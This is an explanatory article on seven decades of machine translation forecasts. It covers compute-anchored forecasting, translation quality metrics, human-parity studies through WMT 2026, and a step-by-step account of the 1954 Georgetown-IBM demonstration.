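# Machine Translation Forecasts since 1954: A Test of Predicting AI from Computing Power

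## What was predicted, and how such predictions can be tested

Machine translation (MT) is the translation of text or speech by a computer program without human help during the process. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a vice president of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener to ask whether a computer might translate, even if only scientific papers and inelegantly. Wiener doubted it, because he thought the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague. Weaver still sent a memorandum on the subject to some 200 acquaintances in July 1949. The historian John Hutchins credits that memorandum with launching MT as a scientific enterprise in *The precursors and the pioneers*.

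Dated forecasts of machine translation began in earnest with a public demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University in 1954, and have continued since. Some forecasters were building systems, while others analysed what a translator has to know, sat on expert panels, or estimated when computers would be powerful enough. This last approach is worth testing carefully because many current forecasts of advanced AI also start from compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to build or run a system, or the hardware capacity to perform them.

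Translation suits such a test because its goal has hardly changed. From the mid-1950s, most researchers assumed that MT should be fully automatic and at least as good as human work, according to Hutchins in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), meaning unedited output as good as an average human translator's. Professional translators do the same job, so a judge can compare their work with the machine's. Many of the forecasts have also come due, giving forecasters seven decades of feedback. Forecasters of human-level AI have almost none because nobody has yet built such a machine, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

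### Three families of system

In the oldest family of methods, people write a bilingual dictionary and grammar rules, and the program applies them to each sentence. Andrew Booth, a British computer builder, and Richard Richens, who worked on plant-breeding abstracts, tried a simple version in 1948, by hand and with punched cards. They cut words into stems and endings, so that Latin *amat* gave "love" plus the note "third person singular". Their translation of a French sentence about growth hormones began "v not is not/step astonish v of establish", where v marks a word or ending left untranslated and the slash marks a choice the method could not make (*pas* means both "not" and "step"). Later systems added rules for analysing whole sentences. Transfer systems convert the source sentence's structure into one for the target language, while interlingua systems translate through a language-neutral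 representation of meaning. Progress in both depends on people writing more and better rules. Hutchins reports that new theories nearly always did worse in full use than their first trials on small samples had suggested.

Statistical translation replaces hand-written rules with probabilities estimated from texts that people have already translated. Weaver had proposed statistical methods in 1949. Researchers dropped them in the early 1960s, and IBM's Candide project revived them at the end of the 1980s. Given a French sentence f, the program looks for the English sentence e that is most probable. Brown et al., in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, start from Bayes' theorem:

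P(e given f) = P(e) × P(f given e) ÷ P(f)

Since P(f) is the same for every candidate, the program can ignore it and choose the e that maximises P(e) × P(f given e). P(e), the language model, measures how likely the sentence is as English, and P(f given e), the translation model, measures how well the French fits it. Brown (1990) suggests thinking of the translation model as supplying candidate words and the language model as ordering them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the French is *il a faim*. "He has hunger" scores 0.000001 as English and 0.5 as a match for the French, while "he is hungry" scores 0.0001 and 0.1. The products are 0.0000005 and 0.00001, so the program chooses "he is hungry", whose product is twenty times larger, even though "he has hunger" matches the French better.

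Neural translation also learns from examples, but a single network estimates P(e given f) directly. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns each word or word fragment of the source into a list of numbers, combines these lists through many layers so that each reflects its context, and computes a probability for every possible next word of the translation. The program picks a likely word, feeds it back in, and repeats until the sentence is complete. Training adjusts the parameters, over millions of sentence pairs, to make the human translator's words more probable. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a training text in parallel and so makes good use of large computers. Today's general language models use the same design but learn to predict the next word of any text,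 in many languages. A user can ask such a model for a translation, supply a whole document, and add instructions about tone or terminology. These models can grow in size and training data as far as the budget for compute and the supply of text allow, which is why forecasts from computing power apply to translation to some extent.

### Ways of reasoning to a date

The simplest basis for a forecast is expert intuition, where an informed person or panel gives a date without an explicit model. Forecasters can also use task decomposition, which means splitting the task into parts and judging which of them machines can do, and when. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, reasoned this way in 1963. He thought that machines could already convey the general idea of a text, but that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning. He gave no year for this step, but said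 it "may take some time and significant innovation".

Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the time an editor spends per word, without modelling its cause. The best-known example in computing is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Armstrong and colleagues propose checking such a trend by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law would have, at least in any world that kept a technological civilisation and perhaps a free market. But this check doesn't show what people will be able to do with the chips.

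Compute-anchored forecasting tries to close that gap by estimating how much compute a capability needs and then dating it by when that much becomes affordable. The best-known modern example is Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI stands for transformative AI, a system with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The method has four steps, given here with Cotra's inputs as summarised in Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*:

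1. Choose an anchor, the amount of compute that the capability requires. Cotra took several from biology. The processing that a human brain does between birth and the age of 32 led to a median of about 10^28 operations, and the processing done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution to about 10^41.
2. Project the price of hardware. Cotra assumed that the cost of a given amount of computation would halve roughly every two and a half years, and eventually level off.
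3. Project spending. Cotra had the largest training budgets doubling every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output.
4. Project gains in algorithmic efficiency, because better methods reach the same result with fewer operations. Cotra assumed that the compute required would halve every two to three years.

Spending multiplied by operations per dollar gives the compute that a project can buy. Multiplying again by the gain in efficiency gives what forecasters call effective compute, and the forecast date is the year in which effective compute reaches the anchor. If growth is steady, the arithmetic is short:

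years to wait = log(anchor ÷ effective compute now) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

How long a gap takes to close depends heavily on the growth factor. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that Cotra's forecast and a successor to it assumed a yearly factor of 3.6, but that the factor was 10.7 according to later data. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years to close at 3.6 a year and about 12 years at 10.7.

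Forecasters can extend past records of prices, budgets and efficiency, but they have to estimate the anchor, which is the compute an unbuilt system would need. Cotra's own anchors lie thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Armstrong and colleagues note that whenever an expert names a level of computing power and uses Moore's law to date it, readers still have to trust the expert that this level is enough. They also distinguish grind, which is progress that comes reliably from work and money, from insight, which nobody can schedule. A compute-anchored forecast assumes that grind will be enough or that any insights needed will arrive in time.

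Many forecasts mix these styles. A workable rule is to classify each one by the reason for its date. If a forecaster mentions faster computers but would have named the same year without them, the forecast is expert intuition.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring uses the exact wording published at the time. Later clarifications do not count, since people tend to remember their own predictions as better than they were. Armstrong and colleagues apply this rule to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI. Dreyfus later denied ever having claimed that AI's achievements were impossible, but they judge Dreyfus by the 1965 paper, which strongly suggests that progress had a limit.

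The next step is to determine the predicted date. "Within ten years" means by the tenth year. If a forecaster gives a range and the event falls outside it, the end nearer the event counts. In the 2016 expert survey that Levermore (2023) checked, respondents estimated how many years would pass before a milestone had a 10, 50 and 90% chance of being feasible. When a survey collects several such estimates, the 50% year is the forecast.

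The target needs the most care, because "as good as a human" can mean several things. Hutchins observes that translation has never had a perfect form, and that one text may have several good translations for different circumstances. A chemist deciding whether a Russian paper is worth reading needs much less than a publisher does. Five milestones cover most of what forecasters have promised:

- Gist milestone: raw machine output lets a reader learn what a text is about.
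- Editing milestone: correcting machine output takes a professional less time than translating from scratch.
- Amateur milestone: output is about as good as that of a fluent bilingual with no training in translation.
- Sentence parity: judges find no significant difference between machine and professional translations of isolated sentences.
- Document parity: expert judges find no significant difference on whole texts, across genres.

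All five describe what a system can do without specifying how. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that capabilities are probably easier to forecast over long periods than technical solutions, because economic incentives are more strongly tied to capabilities.

Some forecasts carry a condition, most often that funding continues. If the condition failed, the forecast is untested rather than wrong. For all other forecasts, the error is the number of years between the forecast date and the year in which systems reached the milestone. A forecast of 1970 for something that happened in 1990 was twenty years too early. If systems have not yet reached the milestone, the error so far is a minimum. A claim that something is impossible has no error in years, and it stands unless a system does the thing, which would show the claim to be false.

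Someone other than the forecaster should score the predictions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009 in a 1999 book. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing two years' grace. The volunteers rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false, and the rest unclassifiable. One of the reviews that Kurzweil commissioned rated 127 out of 147 predictions (86%) correct.

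### Earlier reviews of AI predictions

The most systematic attempt to grade AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. It found that the dates varied widely, but most often fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of old predictions that had already failed as well as new ones. It also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, and the 2014 paper repeats this result.

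That last result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The comparison had apparently relied on a column that recorded each person's type of argument, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Five people, including Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error. When Armstrong redid the comparison by profession, 54% of the dates from researchers working on artificial general intelligence fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers. The numbers are small, but the groups seem to differ. The wide scatter of predicted dates does not depend on the faulty column.

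The 2014 paper sorts predictions by type (dated outcomes, conditional scenarios, plans, and general claims about the field) and by method. Its six methods are causal models, non-causal models such as trends, the outside view (reasoning from a class of similar cases), philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. The paper then examines five famous cases. Comparing two of them shows that neither credentials nor a carefully broken-down plan would have identified the better forecaster. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding event of AI, had excellent credentials and a plan that broke the work down well, but they were badly wrong to think that ten people could make a significant advance in a summer on problems that included getting machines to use language. Dreyfus had no background in computing, yet he was right in 1965 that the methods of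 the day would fail on the ambiguity of human language, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit.

Even so, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models do better than judgement alone. They rely on research into expert performance in other fields, and on Kurzweil, whose extrapolations of computing trends held up better than the self-assessments. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish this conclusion, but it is a reasonable hypothesis to test on translation, where there are more forecasts with known outcomes.

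In a separate study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that some notorious forecasts were milder than their reputation. Herbert Simon claimed in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. A 1970 magazine article attributed to Marvin Minsky a promise of human-level intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors elsewhere. Muehlhauser also found that, of 65 individual forecasts others had collected, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews. For the years 1971 to 1992, the collectors had found only three forecasts, all based on projecting when computers would match an estimate of the brain's computing power.

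### Limits of the test

A way of reasoning that dates progress in translation well could fail in other fields simply because translation programs have an enormous stock of finished human translations to learn from. Few other kinds of skilled work have anything similar. The record is also small. It contains a few dozen forecasts divided among four styles, and some styles have only a handful, so one lucky date could change the ranking. Nor are the forecasts independent, since forecasters read one another.

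The surviving forecasts are also not a fair sample, because people repeat the prescient ones and the absurd ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that people who expect a technology soon have more reason to say so publicly, and that collectors tend to record "it will happen by 2029" as a prediction but overlook the person who bet against it. After comparing public statements with surveys, AI Impacts very roughly estimates that these two biases together move the median predicted date earlier by less than a decade. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes a further bias in expert forecasts, which arises because people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it.

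Hindsight can also bias the sorting. Anyone who knows which forecasts came true will be tempted to attribute the successes to a serious model and the failures to a hunch. Taking the reasons only from the original text solves just part of the problem. Grace noticed that the same people often give reasons on one occasion and none on another, and that Kurzweil's date barely changes whether or not his argument mentions hardware. In such cases, the style assigned to a forecast depends partly on which of the forecaster's texts a collector found.

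## How good machine translation has been, from the first scores to 2026

The year in which systems reached a milestone depends partly on how they were measured. Evaluators have found the same program equal to professional translators in some tests and clearly worse in others, depending on which texts they used, who judged the translations, and how much of each text the judges could see.

### Ratings, automatic scores and error marking

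The oldest way to measure translation quality is to ask readers. In the 1960s judges rated Russian–English output for how clearly it read and how faithfully it carried the meaning, qualities that later evaluators called fluency and adequacy. A rater judging adequacy compares the translation with the source text or a trusted human version, but a rater judging fluency can work from the translation alone. Much of the modern evidence comes from WMT, an annual competition that began as a workshop in 2006, in which research groups and companies translate the same unseen texts. WMT's judges used to rank several translations of a sentence from best to worst. In 2017 WMT switched to direct assessment, in which a judge scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100.

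These scores depend on who the raters are. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study of 11 languages in which crowd workers rated machine output more generously than professional translators did, and corrected very little of it. A rater who misses a subtle mistranslation won't lower the score for it. Human ratings are also slow and expensive, so developers rely on automatic scores day to day.

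The best-known automatic score is BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002. It counts the word sequences that machine output shares with a human reference translation:

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p2 is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p4 for four-word sequences. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Developers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set and multiply it by 100.

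Suppose the reference is "the minister will visit the factory on Monday" and a program writes "the minister will visit the plant on Monday". Seven of the program's eight words occur in the reference, as do five of its seven two-word sequences, three of its six three-word sequences and two of its five four-word sequences. The product of the four fractions is 0.125 and its fourth root is 0.595, so the score is 59.5. A program that stops after "the minister will visit" would score 100 without the brevity penalty, which cuts its score to 36.8. A program that writes "the minister will not visit the factory on Monday" reverses the meaning but scores 59.7, slightly more than the program that used a good synonym.

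Edit rate has the same weakness. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions, substitutions and moves that would turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. Both full sentences in the example need one change in eight words, so their edit rate is 12.5%. Evaluators can avoid the synonym problem by asking a translator to correct the output as little as possible and counting those corrections. That count still leaves out the time the translator spent finding the mistake, so studies of working translators measure time per word.

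Comparing a machine translation with a reference becomes less useful as programs improve, because a good translation can differ from the reference in many ways. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) considered such comparisons nearly useless for judging human translations or machine translations close to that level. Their judges could not distinguish their best system's translations from a professional's in quality, yet the system's BLEU score was only 28.4.

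Newer metrics, such as MetricX and xCOMET, are neural networks that learn from past human ratings. They handle synonyms better but have other weaknesses. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used such metrics to choose among as many as 26 candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of those flags, all involving Indonesian, were mistaken. Of 198 translations that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. On older texts with human ratings, the metrics gave the higher score to the translation people preferred in only 56 to 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

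Developers can also train a program to score well on a metric. At WMT in 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in every language pair except one, but did considerably worse with human judges. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suggest this happened because its developers had used similar metrics to train it.

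In the most careful method in regular use, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark every error and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula converts these into penalty points. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler method, the translator marks each error as minor or major and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. Both methods reveal little about style. Professionals also do not always agree. When several judges scored the same passages at WMT in 2025, the correlation between their scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai.

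### The parity claims of 2016 and 2018

In 2016 Google published a paper on its first large neural system, subtitled "Bridging the Gap between Human and Machine Translation". Google had asked bilingual raters to score translations of isolated sentences from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the older statistical system averaged 4.9, the neural system 5.4 and human translators 5.5. From Chinese to English, the averages were 3.7, 4.3 and 4.6. This was a large improvement in a single step, but human translators still scored higher in all six directions that Google tested, and simple sentences without context are the easiest for a program to translate.

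Two years later, Microsoft went further and claimed human parity, which Hassan and colleagues defined as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. They translated Chinese news sentences from the 2017 WMT test set using a combination of nine neural networks. Bilingual crowd workers saw each sentence with one translation, without knowing where the translation came from, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning. Each system received at least 1,827 ratings in the main comparison. Microsoft's system averaged 69.0, and the professional translation it had commissioned averaged 68.5. Translators who corrected output from Google Translate averaged 67.3, WMT's own reference translation 62.1, and the public versions of Microsoft's and Google's translators 56.0 and 54.1. Microsoft found the same result on three further samples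 of sentences, but did not claim that it would apply to other languages or kinds of text.

Microsoft released its data, and two groups soon re-examined the result. Toral and colleagues noticed that half of the "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English. WMT had translated them into Chinese for an earlier task, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original text, so it should be easier for a program to translate. Toral and colleagues had five people rank three translations of each of 503 sentences, which were shown in order with the neighbouring sentences visible. They converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating players from the results of their games. On sentences originally in Chinese, the professional translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. On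 sentences originally in English, Microsoft's system scored higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant.

The choice of judges also mattered. Two of the five were professional translators and three were language-technology researchers. On the originally Chinese sentences, the professionals put the human translation ahead by 2.25 to 1.20, while the researchers put it ahead by only 1.32 to 0.94, which was not significant. But two professionals are very few, and even they agreed with each other only modestly. Probably the most damaging finding for Microsoft came from the crowd workers' own scores. Toral and colleagues reanalysed them for the originally Chinese sentences, and the human translation was significantly better there too.

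The other group looked at context. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) reports and extends an experiment that Läubli and two co-authors first published in 2018. Professional translators compared Microsoft's output with the same human translation, using only articles originally written in Chinese. Each comparison showed either a single sentence or a whole article. Those rating accuracy could see the Chinese, while those rating fluency saw only the English.

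| What the judges compared | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

All the differences are significant except the one for accuracy on single sentences. One article shows why context matters. Microsoft's system translated the name of a Hong Kong event as the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and as the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. A reader who sees only the second sentence, and cannot read Chinese, has no reason to suspect an error.

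At WMT in 2018, an English–Czech system significantly outscored the human reference. In 2019, when WMT used only texts originally written in English and showed judges the surrounding document, they rated the human translation significantly higher than the same system's.

Microsoft's result therefore holds only in part. Professional translators judged its system's sentences as accurate as a human's when they saw them one at a time, even when the source text was originally written in Chinese. But they did not find the system's sentences as fluent, and when they read the whole article, they no longer judged its translation as accurate as the human's.

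Läubli and colleagues also compared the human translation with a second professional one, which an editor had polished heavily for fluency. Judges found the second translation significantly less accurate than the first. The machine was not significantly less accurate than this second version, even on whole articles. One bilingual author checked a sample of 150 sentences without knowing which translation was which, and found errors in 81 sentences of the first human version, 103 of the second and 118 of the machine's. Professional translations therefore vary widely in quality, and the result of a parity test can depend on which professional the organisers hired.

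### Language models against professionals, 2024–2026

By 2024 general language models had overtaken specialised translation systems. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine of that year's 11 language pairs. In seven of the 11, the human reference was in the winning cluster, the top group, which significance tests could not divide. In the other four, at least one program's translation was significantly better than the human one.

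WMT also had professionals mark errors with MQM in three language pairs that year. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared those results with earlier ones. The human reference ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none in 2024. That year it came second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and the two references from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. The share of reference passages with at least one error ranged from 19% for Spanish in 2024 to 87% for the Chinese–English set of 2023, where the human translation finished twelfth of 16.

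The 2025 round is the most informative. WMT deliberately picked difficult news, speech and social-media texts and kept documents whole. It used only texts originally written in the source language, and for most language pairs it hired professional translators to rate the results, so it answered most of the objections raised in 2018. Human translations were available for 15 of the 16 pairs that people rated. The table shows their scores beside those of the best program. Most are ESA scores out of 100, but negative numbers are MQM penalties, where closer to zero is better.

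| Language pair | Human | Best program | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | Human |
| English–Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | Human |
| English–Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | Human |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | Human |
| Japanese–Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 | Human |
| English–Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 | Neither |
| English–Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | Program |
| English–Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | Program |
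| Czech–Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | Program |
| English–Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | Program |
| English–Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | Program |
| English–Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | Program |
| English–Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | Program |
| Czech–German | 82.8 | 90.7 | Program |
| English–Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | Program |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best program in 12 of the 15 pairs. The judges preferred the human version in five pairs, by almost ten points in Icelandic, so they were not simply biased towards machine prose. But some of the machine victories are less convincing than they look. One judge supplied all the ratings for English–Czech, and another supplied all those for Czech–German. The Russian human translation, which scored 70.5, was probably not very good. Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's professional translations are not necessarily revised the way a sworn translation or a published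 book would be.

This last caveat matters more for some forecasts than for others. Bar-Hillel's standard was the average human translator, and an ordinary commissioned translation is a reasonable stand-in for that translator's work. A forecast that machines would equal the best human translators set a higher standard, which WMT did not test.

Kanojia and colleagues, who took part in the 2026 round, recalculated its rankings from the published human ratings for 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch came first among 44 systems, but this is weak evidence that it was better than the best machine translation. Human translations existed for only six of the pairs, so the ranking compares averages over different texts. Human translators had already won three of those six pairs (English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese) in 2025. Human translations from scratch averaged 83.7, while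 Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged between 82 and 83 on a larger and different set of passages, so the small gap means little. Translators who corrected machine output came second when Kanojia and colleagues averaged by document, but eighth when they averaged by passage.

The same ratings suggest that people still translate better than machines when a text comes with a video or a screenshot. Many of the 2026 texts did, and judges checked the translations against that material. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on plain text but 74.7 on these documents. Human translators working from scratch did about as well on speech (83.4) as on everything else (83.8). The samples differ again, so this is only weak evidence.

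*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that gave a different order. It put corrected machine output first, with an average rank of 1.3, and human translation from scratch in the middle of the table, at 13.3. The judge may give higher scores to polished text, or lower scores to the freer wording of people who translate from scratch. Its scores alone would suggest that machines had passed unaided translators by a wide margin, but the human ratings do not support that conclusion.

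#### Literary and specialist texts

Fiction scored higher than any other genre at WMT in 2025. The best program scored above 94 in eight of the 12 languages where judges gave fiction ESA scores. These scores are weak evidence about literary translation because the English source was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, which WMT had not selected for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues also note that a method based on marking errors may reward a correct translation that has lost the author's voice.

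These results don't cover law, medicine or finance, because WMT chose genres that judges could assess without specialist knowledge. In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese–English test from finance, healthcare, law and science after finding that 22 systems scored within eight points of one another on an older general test. Cohere's technical report *North Small Translate* (2026) treats a widely used 2024 test set as mostly solved by the best systems and much easier than the WMT texts of 2026. The older tests have become too easy for the best programs, but the WMT ratings can't show whether those programs match a good legal translator on a long contract.

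#### Languages with little data

The amount of available text explains only part of the pattern. Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, has far less translated text than Japanese, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human translation into Bhojpuri and lost to the one into Japanese. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best program's lead over the human translation is statistically significant but practically meaningless. Judges gave both translations less than 10 out of 100 and barely agreed with one another, so either the translations or the ratings were nearly worthless.

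### When systems reached each milestone

Unless otherwise noted, each date below is when machine translation first reached the milestone for at least one language pair and kind of text. "Widely translated" languages include Chinese, Russian, German, Spanish and Czech.

| Milestone | Widely translated languages | Icelandic and Estonian | Maasai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist | 1960s for specialists, late 1990s for the public | By 2025 at the latest | Not shown |
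| Editing | About 2010 for technical texts | No date from these ratings | Not shown |
| Amateur | 2018 at the earliest, 2024–2025 at the latest | Probably by 2025, untested | Not shown |
| Sentence parity | 2018 for accuracy alone, 2024–2025 overall | Unlikely by 2025 | Not shown |
| Document parity | 2024–2025 for many pairs, disputed | Not reached in 2025 | Not shown |

Machines have reached the gist milestone for every widely translated language. From the mid-1960s, scientists at Euratom in Italy and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee read raw Russian–English output to find out what papers were about. They knew their subjects, so they could guess the meaning despite many errors. The strongest evidence against dating the milestone to the 1960s comes from reading tests of that decade, in which people read machine output more slowly than human translations and understood less of it. For general readers,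 a safer date is the late 1990s, when AltaVista's Babel Fish put free translation between major European languages on the web.

The editing milestone depends on time as well as quality. In timing studies of professionals, it was reached around 2010 for technical texts in the larger European languages, and later for freer kinds of writing. Editing need not lower quality much, since corrected output scored almost as well as translation from scratch in Microsoft's 2018 ratings. The main dispute is over how much time editing saves translators and on which texts, not whether it ever saves any.

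No study cited here compared a program with ordinary fluent bilinguals, so none properly tested the amateur milestone. Hassan and colleagues said in 2018 that their system significantly exceeded crowd-sourced translation by non-professionals. But they complained that many crowd workers barely knew one of the languages or pasted in machine output, so this was a low bar. For widely translated languages, machines have almost certainly reached the milestone, at some point between 2018 and 2025. The later date is an inference from programs that match commissioned professionals on difficult documents, which have very likely passed untrained bilinguals too.

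For Chinese–English, 2018 can be defended as the date of sentence parity if a forecast meant accuracy on isolated news sentences. Judges still found the human sentences more fluent, so the evidence for parity in overall quality came later, with the WMT results of 2024 and 2025 for many widely translated languages. Judges in those tests rated the best programs at least as highly as humans, even though they saw the translations in context, which had favoured humans in the earlier experiments.

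Document parity is the milestone still in dispute. In 2025 the best program equalled or beat the commissioned human translation in nine of 15 language pairs, excluding Maasai. On that evidence, machines reached parity with ordinary professional work in 2024 or 2025 for pairs such as English–Chinese, English–Ukrainian and English–Serbian. They had not reached it by 2025 from English into Icelandic, Estonian, Japanese or Egyptian Arabic, or from Japanese into Chinese. The strongest objection to the positive results is that the definition requires parity across genres, while WMT covered only a handful, averaged the results across them, and used human translations of uneven quality. A forecast of parity on news, conversation and light fiction has therefore come true for the pairs that reached parity in these tests, but one that included contracts, medical reports and published novels cannot yet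 be judged.

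## Promises by the people building the systems

Many of the earliest dates for these milestones came from people building translation systems. They knew their own programs better than anyone, but they seldom published a calculation to support a date, so their promises count as expert intuition. There are too few promises to show how often such forecasts fail, but individual cases can show in detail how one went wrong. The first case is also the best documented.

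### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences onto punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The machine needed six or seven seconds per sentence, according to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954). About 100 general-purpose computers existed at the time. The 701 cost $500,000, and its eleven units covered roughly the area of a tennis court. Most newspaper readers had never heard of a computer doing anything except arithmetic, and the story made front pages across the United States.

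The project was Leon Dostert's idea. He ran Georgetown University's Institute of Languages and Linguistics and had organised the simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. When the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) invited him to the first conference on machine translation in 1952, he wrote a talk full of doubts, but on the way there he began to question them and destroyed the script (Ornstein 1955, in *Mechanical Translation*). He left the conference convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory, and persuaded IBM to take part. The linguist Paul Garvin wrote the translation rules, and Peter Sheridan, an IBM mathematician, turned them into about 2,400 program steps.

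The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, some whole Russian words and others stems or endings. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructed the list of sentences from several sources and counted 61, ignoring small variants. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal". Journalists preferred the general ones, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

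### One sentence, step by step

Each dictionary entry had one or two English equivalents and three codes. The first code determined which rule the program ran. The program could check the other two when running rules on neighbouring items. The table reproduces the entries Ornstein printed for one of the journalists' favourite sentences, *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*.

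| Item | First equivalent | Second equivalent | Rule | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | | 6 | |
| ugl- | coal | angle | 2 | 25 |
| -a | of | (nothing) | 3 | 222, 25 |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | | 6 | |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation | the relation | 5 | |
| -yem | by | (nothing) | 3 | |
| dlyin- | length | | 6 | |
| -i | of | (nothing) | 3 | 25 |
| dug- | arc | | 6 | |
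| -i | of | (nothing) | 3 | 25 |
| k | to | for | 2 | 23 |
| radyius- | radius | | 6 | 221 |
| -u | to | (nothing) | 3 | |

Rule 6 copies out the first equivalent and leaves the order alone, so the program starts with "magnitude". The rest goes as follows:

1. The dictionary has no entry for *ugla*, so the program splits it into *ugl-* and *-a*.
2. For *ugl-*, rule 2 checks the next item for signal 221, which selects the first equivalent, or 222, which selects the second. The ending *-a* carries 222, so the program chooses "angle".
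3. For *-a*, rule 3 looks back for signal 23. It finds none, so the program takes "of" and moves it in front of the noun, giving "of angle".
4. After "is determined", rule 5 looks ahead from *otnoshyenyi-* for signal 25, finds it on the ending of *dlyini*, and selects "the relation". Rule 3 then puts "by" in front.
5. *Dlyini* and *dugi* work like *ugla* and give "of length" and "of arc".
6. For *k*, rule 2 finds 221 on *radyius-* and selects "to". The ending *-u* would add a second "to", but this time rule 3 finds signal 23, on *k*, and the program prints nothing for it.

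The result is "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

The second step got the most attention. *It's all done by machine* (Ubell, 1954) told readers of the New York Herald Tribune that the root *ugl* means either "angle" or "coal", and that the machine worked out which was meant. But *ugla* is not ambiguous in Russian. As Hutchins points out, angle (*ugol*) and coal (*ugol'*) are separate words, and "of coal" is *uglya*. The program had to choose between them only because Garvin's dictionary cut off the endings.

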